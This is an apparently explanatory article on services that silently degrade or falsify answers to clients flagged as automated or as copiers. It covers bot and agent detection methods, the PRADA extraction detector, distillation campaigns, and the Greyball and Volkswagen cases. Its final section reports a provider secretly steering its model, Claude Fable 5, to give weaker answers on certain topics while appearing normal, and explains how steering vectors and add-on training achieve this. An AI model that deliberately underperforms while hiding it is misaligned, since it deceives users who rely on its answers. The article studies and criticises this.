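# Silent alteration of answers by services that detect automated language-model use

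## What selective output poisoning is, and why a service would keep quiet

Selective output poisoning is the practice of giving degraded or false answers, without notice, only to clients or requests that a detector has flagged. The service that answers may be a company that runs a language model, a reseller of somebody else's model, a search engine or an ordinary website. The client is whoever asks, and an automated client is a program that asks without a person at each step. The detector is the rule or classifier the service uses to decide that a client or request is suspect. It may look for programs of any kind, or for a narrower group such as competitors, copiers or government inspectors.

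The definition covers only alterations that are both selective and silent. It excludes quietly moving all customers to a cheaper model, because nobody is singled out, and it excludes giving a flagged customer a weaker model if the service tells them. Poisoning of training data is a separate threat in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, as ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* explains. In output poisoning, the service alters what it returns to a client and may leave its own model unchanged. Prompt injection is also separate, because it relies on instructions that an attacker plants in text a model will read, whereas a poisoned answer can be wrong without containing any instructions.

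### APIs, tokens, agents and distillation

Programs reach many services through an application programming interface (API), an address that accepts requests in a fixed format and returns answers as data. If a website has no API, a program can still scrape it by fetching the page a person would see and picking out what it needs.

A language model produces its answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The same question can therefore get different answers, and occasionally a wrong one, even when nobody intends to mislead the client. Some APIs return part of the probabilities along with the text, but many return only the text. For example, after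 the words "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.97 and "Sydney" a probability of 0.02. A client who receives only the word "Canberra" cannot tell whether someone has changed those probabilities to 0.80 and 0.19.

A language-model agent is a program that lets a model choose each step. The program carries out that step, such as running a search, opening a page or executing code, and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. An agent is a client of both the company that runs the model and every site it visits, and a false answer from either becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next action.

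Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of large AI developers, separates authorised from adversarial distillation partly by permission and partly by access. A company that distils its own model can train the student on the teacher's internal probabilities. An outsider often has only the outputs, collects them in bulk, and in many cases breaks the terms of use by training on them. Adversarial distillation is hard to detect because the requests can look innocent. For example, one method in the brief is to have the strong model grade other models' answers and explain its grading, which many researchers also do without intending to copy the model.

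### What a service can do about a suspect

The simplest response is refusal, in which the service returns an error or closes the account. A challenge lets the client continue if it passes a test. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers website owners both a CAPTCHA that a person has to solve and a problem that the browser solves in the background. Akamai (2022) sells a challenge that makes the client use up processor time. A service can also delay the client by capping the number of requests per hour or answering slowly. Or it can use visible fallback, passing the request to a weaker model and telling the user. Anthropic does this with flagged biology and cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026).

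Silent alteration needs no special engineering, because vendors already sell tools for it. DataDome, which sells bot detection, documents a "custom" response alongside the usual blocks and CAPTCHAs. It passes the suspect request to the website with an extra tag, and the site's own software decides what to do. The documentation suggests hiding some of the data or sending alternate content. Akamai's *Security Failover Protection* describes an alternate page or site to which a customer can send bots to mislead them. The fact that vendors sell these tools does not show how many websites use them, and a website that does has no reason to announce it.

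Some responses are borderline cases of selective output poisoning. Akamai also offers to serve bots a stored copy of a page instead of the live one, mainly to reduce server load at busy times. If a client takes yesterday's fare for today's, it has received a false answer, even though the fare was correct when the copy was stored.

### Why silence helps

Refusing a program doesn't stop its operator from trying again. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resale networks in which a new account replaces each banned one; a single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Refusals also help the operator work out what triggers the detector. If a program gets an error from one network address and a normal page from another, the address probably mattered, and the operator can test the browser version and the pace of requests by changing one at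 a time. A false answer gives no such clue until someone discovers that it is false. Until then, the operator has no reason to try again, and the answer goes into a database, a report or a training set as if it were true.

Firms that sell bot protection make this argument too. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) introduced a product that leads suspected crawlers into a maze of machine-written pages. The company said that blocking alerts the attacker and starts an endless arms race. According to Search Engine Roundtable, the tracking firm Nozzle reports the same sequence in Google's search results in autumn 2026, with blocks first and altered pages afterwards. Cloudflare's explanation is weak evidence on its own, because the company has a product to sell.

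Better evidence comes from air fares. For *Scraping airlines bots* (2021), Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues worked with an IT provider that hosts booking sites for several dozen airlines. One of those airlines received about a million requests a day, and its anti-bot product blocked close to 40% of them. The researchers had noticed that when the product blocked a family of bots, it vanished, and its operators could have a modified version running within minutes or even seconds. They had also noticed that the bots vanished just as quickly when the site gave them a price far from the real one, so an obviously false price worked no better than blocking. They therefore built a decoy copy of the booking site, with the same page structure and real fares that the researchers could change at will.

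Their first trial, in December 2019, failed before they had served any false prices. They sent 10% of one family's requests to the decoy, which at first returned correct fares. The family's traffic fell sharply after 23 hours, and when the researchers raised the diverted share to 50%, it disappeared in half an hour. The logs suggested that the bots' operators may have detected the decoy by sending queries with one field filled in wrongly. The real site answered such queries with a notice that no flights were available, while the decoy answered them with fares. Chiapponi and colleagues could not prove that the operators meant these queries as a test, but in a short trial a few days earlier, such queries had begun only after the decoy had been answering for about two hours.

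For the second trial, the researchers fixed the flaw and diverted all requests from another family of bots, which sent 300 to 500 a day, always within the same 40 minutes. After three days of true fares, they raised the price by 5% on a random 10% of requests. The bots kept coming at the same hour and in the same numbers for 53 days, and stopped only on 3 March 2020, the day after the airline's home country introduced its first major pandemic travel restrictions. The trial covered only one family of bots at one airline, and the operators may have noticed a few odd fares and ignored them, which the server could not detect. Still, the large gap between minutes and 53 days fits the researchers' interpretation that the operators either had no true fares for comparison or checked too coarsely to see a 5% change.

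Silence also has a drawback for the service. A customer whom the service blocks by mistake will complain, and the complaint is evidence that the detector is wrong. A customer wrongly flagged has much less to complain about if the answers merely seem a bit poor, so the service loses its one easy way to learn about its errors.

### A simple model

A small model covers all of these cases. The detector gives each request x a score s(x), and the service sets a threshold t.

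- If s(x) is below t, the service returns its normal answer.
- If s(x) is at or above t, the service returns an altered answer with probability q and the normal answer with probability 1 − q.

Commercial bot detectors commonly use scores and thresholds of this kind. Akamai's product gives every request a "Bot Score" and lets the website's owner monitor requests with low scores, challenge those with intermediate scores and act against those with high scores. Lowering the threshold t catches more programs but also flags more people by mistake.

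Suppose a share f of a client's requests scores at or above the threshold, and the service alters a share q of the answers to those requests. If each altered answer does damage d on average, the expected damage per request is f × q × d. In the second airline trial, f was 1, q was 0.1 and d was 5% of the fare, so the scraped prices were 0.5% too high on average. At about 410 requests a day, that makes about 2,200 false fares over the 53 days.

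A service that alters only some of its answers is harder to catch. If q is 1, a client can find the alteration by checking a single answer against the truth. If q is 0.1 and the service alters answers independently of one another, a client who checks ten answers still has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of finding nothing wrong. The client needs 29 checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one altered answer, and at q = 0.01 it needs 299. These figures assume that all the requests score above the threshold and that the client recognises every altered answer on sight, so a real client would probably need more checks. One correct answer should do little to reassure a client. At q = 0.1, a client who thought it 50% likely that the service was treating it this way should still put the chance at 47% afterwards. The drawback of a low q is weaker protection, since at q = 0.1 nine tenths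 of the answers a copier collects are unaltered.

If the service makes a fresh random choice each time, a client who asks the same question twice may get two different answers and become suspicious. If it fixes the false answer for each client or each question, asking again returns the same false answer, which looks like confirmation.

A client would want to know whether the detector has flagged it, how often the service alters the answers it receives, and how badly. It can't always infer one of these from another. A flagged client may have received nothing false so far because the service very rarely alters answers, and one wrong line in a program that handles payments can do more harm than a hundred slightly clumsy summaries.

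### Motives, and who the adversary is

The motive that model providers discuss most openly is to stop copying. Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and says it is developing safeguards to "reduce the efficacy of model outputs for illicit distillation". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) refers to real-time defences that "can degrade student model performance". Both statements could describe hiding or shortening the model's reasoning, so neither is an admission of giving false answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* adds the safety argument that a student model may pick up the teacher's skill at, say, finding holes in software without the safeguards that limit its use. The service sees the copier as an adversary,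 and it is hard to feel much sympathy for a copier who gets bad data, but an honest client caught by the same detector would see the service as the adversary.

Saving money is a more ordinary motive. Each fare search requires an expensive calculation, and the scraping bots that Chiapponi and colleagues studied never bought a ticket, so the airline can fairly claim to be the injured party. Customers would be the injured party if a paid model service, or a reseller, saved money by giving a weaker model to those it expected not to notice.

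Hindering rivals is more contentious, because the rival may be a paying customer. One example is Anthropic's short-lived hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, which targeted work on building competing models. The service believes such a customer is using its product against it. But the customer, who paid for full answers and believes they received them, will see the service as the adversary, as will an academic whose project happens to resemble a competitor's.

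A service, or an intruder who had broken into it, could also deliberately harm one company by giving its agents faulty code or wrong figures while everyone else got good answers. This cannot be explained as a protective measure, and the adversary is whoever controls the answers.

The remaining motive is to deceive inspectors, and in this case the public sides with the client. Such deception has two well-known precedents, both older than today's language models.

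The ride-hailing company Uber ran a program called Greyball, which The New York Times first reported in March 2017. According to Fortune (2017), when Uber entered a new market, it looked for local regulators by tracking people's behaviour in its app and tracing their credit cards to financial institutions connected with the police. It also drew restricted zones around municipal offices. Suspected officials then got a fake version of the app, with "ghost cars" on the map, and could not hail a ride. If Uber had closed an official's account, he would have known he had been found out, but when a car never arrived he could have blamed bad luck. On 8 March 2017, Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, announced limits on the program's use.

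Volkswagen's case was larger and reversed the usual arrangement, since the party its software recognised got the good behaviour and everyone else got the bad. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles of model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that turned the full emission controls on only when it detected an emissions test. In normal driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The agency's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the software's inputs as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These inputs precisely tracked the federal test procedure, so the software could recognise the inspectors' fixed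 routine, and repeating the test would have produced the same clean result. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, with another $1.5 billion in civil settlements. The EPA had already announced on 25 September 2015, a week after its first notice to the company, that it would screen for such software in its compliance checks from then on.

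## How a service can recognise an automated client

Volkswagen's software needed only a few inputs because the test it had to recognise never varied. A website or model provider has a harder job because its honest visitors use thousands of combinations of device, browser and network, and some of the programs it tries to detect run in the same browsers people use. No single signal separates the two groups reliably, so detectors combine several. Some signals are available from the first request, while others require minutes of observation or weeks of records from many accounts.

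### Network addresses

Every request comes from an IP address, the number to which the service sends its reply. Commercial databases record which company runs each block of addresses, whether the block serves a data centre or home broadband customers, and whether anyone has reported abuse from it. Most people don't browse from a data centre, so a request from one looks suspicious, although people using a virtual private network often appear to.

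In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) measured how well a client's IP address reveals automation. In January and February 2026, they sent 12 tools, including six language-model agents, to a set of websites they had built with different defences. One of the agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, runs in the cloud, and a reputation service classed 88% of its addresses as belonging to hosting companies. The cloud agents offered by Browser Use and Skyvern mostly reached the test sites through residential proxies, which are home connections that carry other people's requests, and the same service classed only 1% or 2% of their addresses as hosting. An agent on the user's own computer has the user's own address, so the address can't distinguish the agent from the user.

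A service that relies on network addresses can also miss an obvious program. Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode let through three simple download scripts whose requests openly identified them as scripts. The researchers attribute this to the product acting only on traffic from known data centres, while these scripts ran on a university network.

### Connection and browser fingerprints

To load a page over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a client first sends a message listing the encryption methods and options it supports. The message's contents depend on the client's software, so a service can condense them into a short code, or fingerprint, and compare it with those of known programs. If a request is labelled as coming from Chrome but its fingerprint matches a programming library, the label is probably false. The method fails when a program drives a real copy of Chrome, because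 Chrome itself then sends the message. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, agents on the researchers' laptops often had the same fingerprint as a browser operated by a person, while ChatGPT Agent had one that no other tool shared.

Once the page has loaded, its scripts can read much more, such as the screen size, installed fonts, number of processor cores and browser permission settings. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found the same unusual pair of values on a different test site. *A Whole New World* (2025) explains that agents look much more alike than people do, partly because many rely on the same few automation libraries.

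A "stealth" mode made some of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested easier to recognise. The mode is meant to disguise an agent by changing what the browser reports about itself, but it often changes one value and leaves a related one alone. The resulting mismatch is rarer among real visitors than the original value was.

The same researchers trained a classifier to identify whether each visit came from a human or a tool, and which tool. It was right 60% of the time using only the network address, 45% using only the TLS fingerprint, and 81% using both. The browser fingerprint alone gave 93%, and all three together gave 99%. These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy on a real website, where visitors would be far more varied, because every "human" visit in the study came from two Linux laptops running Chrome or Firefox.

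Wang and colleagues had less success with browser fingerprints. Their classifier reached an F1 score of about 0.82. F1 accounts for both missed and false detections, and a perfect score is 1. Three of the seven agents produced identical fingerprints on the same Mac, so the classifier often confused them. No human shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the researchers warn that this may only be because the human volunteers used their own computers.

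### How an agent differs from a script

A download script fetches a page's code without running it, so a service whose pages contain code that reports back can detect the script by the missing report. Automation frameworks such as Selenium and Playwright control a real browser, which does run the code, but they follow steps that a programmer wrote in advance and usually fail a puzzle that the programmer didn't foresee.

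A language-model agent often uses one of these frameworks to click and type, but the model looks at each page and chooses what to do next, so it can deal with an unexpected puzzle. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, all three automation frameworks failed when a defence showed them an interactive challenge. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, got past every defence when they ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, but the classifier could identify both. A website may therefore be able to recognise an agent that it can't keep out with a challenge, which makes altering the answers more attractive.

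A service can recognise an agent more clearly by its behaviour on the page than by its browser. Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 undergraduates book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a site that recorded every keystroke, scroll and pointer movement. The students' pointers moved in continuous paths, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to what they clicked. Several agents pasted their text or filled the field directly. Those that typed averaged less than 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, far faster than any student. A classifier that used only behaviour scored 0.999, and one that also used the browser fingerprint made no mistakes. Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself.

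But behaviour depends on the task. When the researchers trained the behavioural classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser fingerprints brought it back to between 0.93 and 0.97. The combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, and the behavioural one needed about three. An agent that came to read one price would have left by then. Wang and colleagues list "serving a different website version" among the ways a website could respond to a detection during the session.

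A website can also design its pages to reveal differences in how clients behave. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a page with a button that appears only when the pointer hovers over a panel. An agent that reads the page's underlying code may find the button without hovering, while one that works from screenshots must move the pointer first. Another page had a quiz whose buttons carried hidden labels that contradicted the visible answers. Using both behavioural and network signals, a simple classifier separated six agents, three traditional crawlers and human visitors with 100% accuracy in the researchers' own set-up. After only three requests, its F1 score was just above 0.6. The Claude and Gemini agents sent almost identical network traffic but differed in how they used the mouse and keyboard.

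A website may be able to tell which model is driving an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models perform tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon through the same control software, and recorded the type and timing of their actions. A classifier identified the best-recognised model with an F1 score of 0.96. This could allow a site to alter its pages only for one company's model. But the patterns it recognised depended on the control software as well as the model. With different control software, the classifier did little better than guessing, although training it on both kinds raised its score to between 0.74 and 0.81.

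Models that the classifier had not been trained on were even harder to identify. Its score for detecting that a model was new was above 0.6 for most of the 14 models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Seed-2.0-Lite, which the classifier had recognised best when trained on it, the score was below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks, because the model behaved like others in the training data. Real websites face this problem constantly, since new models and new control software appear every few weeks.

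### Timing and volume

Older detectors relied heavily on counting requests, and the timing of requests is still useful for spotting automated clients. A person can't read 50 pages in a minute, and few people visit a site at the same time every day. The fare-scraping bots in the second airline trial sent few requests, but they stood out because they visited at the same hour each day.

Request volume is an unreliable signal because a whole office can share one address and look like a single very busy visitor, while an operator who spreads the work over many addresses can look like many quiet ones. Regular timing doesn't prove misuse either, since a hospital's nightly stock check can run as regularly as a scraper. Random pauses hinder detection less than one might expect. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that delays between actions badly hurt a classifier that had never seen them, but that a classifier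 retrained on delayed traffic largely recovered by relying more on where the agent clicked and which keys it pressed.

### PRADA and the pattern of queries

An API doesn't give a service the signals that a web page does, such as pointer movements or screen size. Nearly every API client is a program anyway, so to detect attempts to copy its model, a service has to examine the client's queries. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed what they believed was the first general test of this kind. This was before today's chatbots, when the models at risk were mostly classifiers, models that label an input, such as a picture of a handwritten digit.

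To copy such a model, someone needs pictures for it to label. Real pictures were often in short supply, so copiers made artificial ones by changing earlier pictures in calculated steps. PRADA looks for traces of those steps in the distances between one client's queries:

1. The service runs the model on a new picture and notes the label, say "7".
2. It measures the distance from the new picture to each stored picture from the same client with the same label, and keeps the smallest distance. For pictures, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixels.
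3. It adds this smallest distance to a list. If the distance is above a cut-off, it also stores the picture for later comparisons. The cut-off is the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances among pictures already stored, which keeps near-duplicates out of the store.
4. Once the list has more than 100 entries, the service sets aside any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
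5. If they fit the bell curve too poorly, it raises an alarm.

The test in the fourth step is the Shapiro–Wilk test, which computes

W = (Σ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

Here the dᵢ are the distances, d̄ is their mean, d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest, and the aᵢ are constants based on the expected sorted values of a normal sample. W is close to 1 when the distances form a bell curve and lower when they don't. The service picks a threshold δ and raises the alarm if W is below it.

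Juuti and colleagues based the test on the fact that distances between random points in a bounded space are close to normally distributed. They expected the distances between ordinary customers' pictures to follow a similar pattern, but those between artificial pictures don't. In one attack they tested, the copier creates a new picture by moving each pixel up or down by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard picture of a digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the new picture is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 away from the original, unless some pixels have already reached the end of the scale. A long run of such queries produces a spike at a single distance instead of a bell curve.

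On the digit model, with δ at 0.96, PRADA detected this attack after 120 queries, only 20 of them artificial, and raised no false alarms. It took 5,560 queries to detect an attack that began with thousands of random pictures.

PRADA worked less well on a model that recognises traffic signs. With δ at 0.87, it raised no false alarms but missed one attack completely. Raising δ to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries, but also produced many false alarms for one kind of innocent client, a simulated car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. The car's pictures of one sign are close together and its pictures of different signs are far apart, so its distances don't form a bell curve either. PRADA detects unusual queries, which an honest client can have good reasons to send.

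Even at a low rate, false alarms add up over long use. At the intermediate setting of 0.90, PRADA raised a false alarm in 0.6% of blocks of 50 innocent queries, or about one false alarm per 8,300 queries.

Besides blocking the client after an alarm, Juuti and colleagues suggested returning the model's second or third most likely label, so that the copier would train on plausible mistakes. This is selective output poisoning, and a service that applied it to the approaching car would misidentify the road sign for the car.

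The paper acknowledges that the test examines one client at a time, so a copier with enough accounts can escape it. It estimates that a copier with a single account would need at least three to ten extra queries for every useful one to hide the pattern, which would make copying more expensive but not impossible.

Later researchers found further gaps in PRADA. *ES Attack* (2020) presented a different way of making artificial pictures and ran PRADA on 300,000 of them without a detection. It also judged PRADA too slow for a commercial service. *D-ADD* (2025) argues that PRADA suits attacks that mix real pictures with altered ones, and that in other cases W differs little between malicious and innocent clients. Both papers promote their own methods, so their criticism may be biased, but their results fit what Juuti and colleagues had already seen with traffic signs. The problem is probably worse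 with language models, because a copier who wants to train on a chatbot's answers can use ordinary questions, which are plentiful, instead of artificial inputs.

### Linked accounts and the reported campaigns

The large model providers now put more weight on connections between accounts. The totals that Anthropic reported for the three Chinese laboratories in February 2026 average fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy honest customer could easily match that, so the accounts stood out only when someone looked at them together.

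According to Anthropic, the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. Anthropic says it then used request metadata, the technical details sent with each request, to trace the accounts to particular researchers at the laboratory. This was the smallest of the three campaigns, with just over 150,000 exchanges, or about 1% of the total. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came through hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges. Anthropic noticed that campaign while it was still running, and says nearly half of its traffic moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

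The other clue was the prompts. Anthropic gives an approximate example that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to base its findings on real data with full reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might write something similar, but Anthropic considers it suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. It also has a classifier for prompts that try to make the model write out its reasoning, since such text is valuable for training. Legitimate use can produce both signals. A company that uses one template to process a million invoices also sends repetitive, narrow prompts, and a teacher may want every step of a solution.

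Google describes a similar focus on reasoning. Its Gemini models usually show users only a summary of their internal reasoning, and Google reports that some clients tried to make them output the full version. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that one such effort used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google attributes the extraction attempts it saw to private companies and researchers around the world, and Google (2026) says it disabled accounts in response. A summary of another Google threat report says the company also uses classifiers and protections within the model.

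In a disclosure to the US House Select Committee on China, quoted by Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs for distillation and had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. Then, in late June 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of what it called the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*).

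All of these are the companies' own accounts of events on their own systems. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's February claims as allegations. Anthropic says it had high confidence in its attributions and that industry partners confirmed some of them, but it doesn't say how many innocent accounts its detectors flagged. It also used the announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips, so it had a political interest as well as a commercial one. The details about payment methods and staff profiles are specific enough to make the broad claim credible. They are much weaker evidence that the detectors rarely make mistakes, because a company naturally publishes the cases it is sure about.

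### Recognising a program and recognising its purpose

Most of the signals websites use show only that a visitor is a program, not its purpose. This was often enough when nearly all programs visiting a shop's website were scrapers or search engines. Now the same agent can buy a train ticket for one person and copy a timetable for another, with the same address, browser and typing speed each time. Fayolle and colleagues describe this problem for website owners, some of whom may want to admit agents that make purchases and turn others away.

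Some agents identify themselves. ChatGPT Agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests that a website can check and an impostor would find hard to forge. The signature shows whose agent it is but not what the user wants from it. Signing is also voluntary, and several of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested don't sign their requests.

A model's API is built for use by programs, so automation alone is not evidence of wrongdoing. The service has to infer the client's purpose from prompts, accounts and payments, but that purpose may depend on facts that don't appear in the traffic. For example, no prompt shows whether the model's owner has given permission for distillation. A university group that studies how models grade essays might send the same requests as a competitor that wants to use the model as a grader when training its own.

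### How many of the flagged clients are innocent

A client's purpose is also harder to detect because the targets are rarer. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, and 1% of them, or 10,000, belong to the copiers it is looking for. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it flags 9,000 copier sessions and 9,900 innocent ones. If the service gives false answers in every flagged session, 52% of the sessions affected are innocent, and the 1,000 copier sessions it missed still receive unaltered answers.

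In general, if a share p of sessions are targets, the detector catches a share c of them, and it wrongly flags a share w of the others, then the innocent share of flagged sessions is

w(1 − p) / [w(1 − p) + cp]

The result depends heavily on p, which is how common the targets are. The table varies only p, with the detector's c fixed at 90% and its w at 1%.

| Targets among 1,000,000 sessions | Targets flagged | Innocents flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
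|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 40% | 360,000 | 6,000 | 2% |

The last row is realistic for a website whose operator objects to all bots, since Fayolle and colleagues cite industry estimates that bots make up 30% to 50% of web traffic. If a model provider used a detector that works well on such a site to find a few copiers among its customers, most of the clients it flagged could still be innocent.

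Published accuracy figures are poor evidence of how often detectors wrongly flag people, because researchers rarely test on enough people. The best classifier in the study by Wang and colleagues made no mistakes, but its test set had only about 109 human sessions. A detector that wrongly flags 2.7% of human sessions would still have a 5% chance of making no errors in 109 of them. If 1% of clients were targets, such a detector would flag almost three innocent clients for every target, even if it caught every target. These sessions also came from only 56 students, each of whom repeated every task, so they are weaker evidence than 109 sessions from different people would be.

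False positives fall unevenly across clients. An unusual browser or research project is likely to look suspicious in every session, so some innocent clients may be flagged constantly while most never are. If false alarms were instead independent, with a 1% chance in each session, any client with 100 sessions would have a 63% chance of at least one. A client that is flagged constantly can't discover the problem by comparing today's answers with last month's, because the service may have altered both.

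## Weakening a model's answers: the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

A model provider that has flagged a request can let the model answer but make the answer less useful. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits that did this to requests about building advanced language models. The first edition of the model's system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a major model, listed prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) as example methods (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). A provider could also shorten the model's reasoning or switch to a weaker model without telling the user.

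### How a provider can weaken an answer

Changing the prompt is the easiest method. The provider or the app usually puts its own instructions in front of what the user typed. For flagged requests, a provider could add a line telling the model to keep to textbook generalities, or delete a technical detail from the question. A reseller could do the same, since the method needs no access to the model's internals. The user might notice that the answer ignores something they clearly asked for. They might also get the model to repeat the added line, or find that the bill counts more input tokens than they sent, though a careful provider could prevent both.

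A steering vector works inside the model. As the model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which every layer of the network updates in turn. A provider that wanted worse code, for example, could proceed as follows:

1. It runs the model on a set of expert programming answers and a set of careless ones.
2. It records the activations at one layer and averages them within each set.
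3. It subtracts the expert average from the careless average. The result, v, is a direction that leads from expert text towards careless text.
4. When a flagged request arrives, it adds a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer for each token the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. The effect is easiest to calculate at the last layer, where each token has its own list of numbers w and the model gives it a score w · h. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their scores, and steering changes that difference by α(w₁ − w₂) · v. In the earlier example, the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.97 and "Sydney" 0.02, so their scores differed by about 3.9. If steering reduces the difference by 2.4, the probabilities become roughly 0.80 and 0.19. Steering at an earlier layer also changes what the later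 layers compute, so its effects are harder to predict.

The user sees no added text or noticeable delay. If α is too high, the model may repeat itself or write nonsense, which anyone would notice. A low α makes the answers only a little worse, and a user who sees one has no obvious way to tell it from an ordinary mistake.

PEFT adds a small set of trained numbers to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. In its best-known form, the provider replaces a large table of numbers W in the model with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller tables. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The provider can train this add-on on examples of the weak answers it wants, store it alongside the main model and switch it on only for flagged requests. This is probably the hardest of the methods to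 notice, because training can make the model write fluent, normal-length answers that are weak on one subject. A user who asks again gets a similar weak answer, as they would from a model that performs poorly on the subject.

A cruder method is to limit the long chain of reasoning that many models write before they answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that this may barely lower scores on some tasks. Mythos 5, a restricted version of Claude Fable 5, attempted the six proof problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 98.3% at low effort and 99.8% at each of the three higher settings, although it used an average of about 42,000 tokens per attempt at the lowest setting and 100,000 at the highest. A user might notice quicker replies or a lower token count, but both vary from question to question.

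Finally, the provider can silently pass the request to a weaker model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, Fable 5 solved 95% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6%. A customer who unknowingly received Opus 4.8 would see about six more failures per hundred such tasks, and could easily attribute them to chance. On the hardest part of another coding benchmark, FrontierCode, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, so a customer with very difficult problems would be more likely to notice. The writing style, speed and knowledge of recent events may also reveal the swap, and a customer with enough answers can test for it statistically.

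Using a weaker model or shortening the reasoning saves the provider money. With the other three methods, the provider still runs the full model and saves nothing, so they make sense mainly when the aim is to withhold help.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. It is the same trained model as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but with extra safeguards for public use. According to the passage Willison quotes, the hidden limits applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Anthropic's examples were building pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), building systems that spread training over many machines, and designing AI chips. The user would get no notice, and Fable would not hand the request to another model.

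Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer. If they sent ten times the average, 3% would have. In the simple model earlier, f was close to zero for almost every customer but may have been large for a few.

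The passage doesn't mention false answers, but Willison described a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, described deliberate sabotage. Anthropic expected the model to be less effective at this work but otherwise to behave much the same, and wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully". The difference between a false answer and a weakened one may not matter much to the user. If a provider steers a model away from the best design for a training system, the model may recommend a worse one as if it were the best it knew.

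The subject of a request triggered the limits, regardless of whether a person or a program had sent it. A person asking about training clusters in the chat app could set them off, while a program summarising ten thousand invoices overnight would not. The case is therefore not evidence that any provider has weakened answers because the client was automated. It does show that a leading provider had built a way to weaken selected answers silently and was willing to use it in a public product. The same method would work with any detector, including one that looks for programs. Automated clients would also be more vulnerable than people, because often nobody reads the answers as they arrive.

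### The reversal, and some errors in the reporting

Protests began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that by the next day Anthropic had told Fortune it would make the limits visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic then announced through its developer account that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, starting that week. The card's changelog records the replacement under 11 June.

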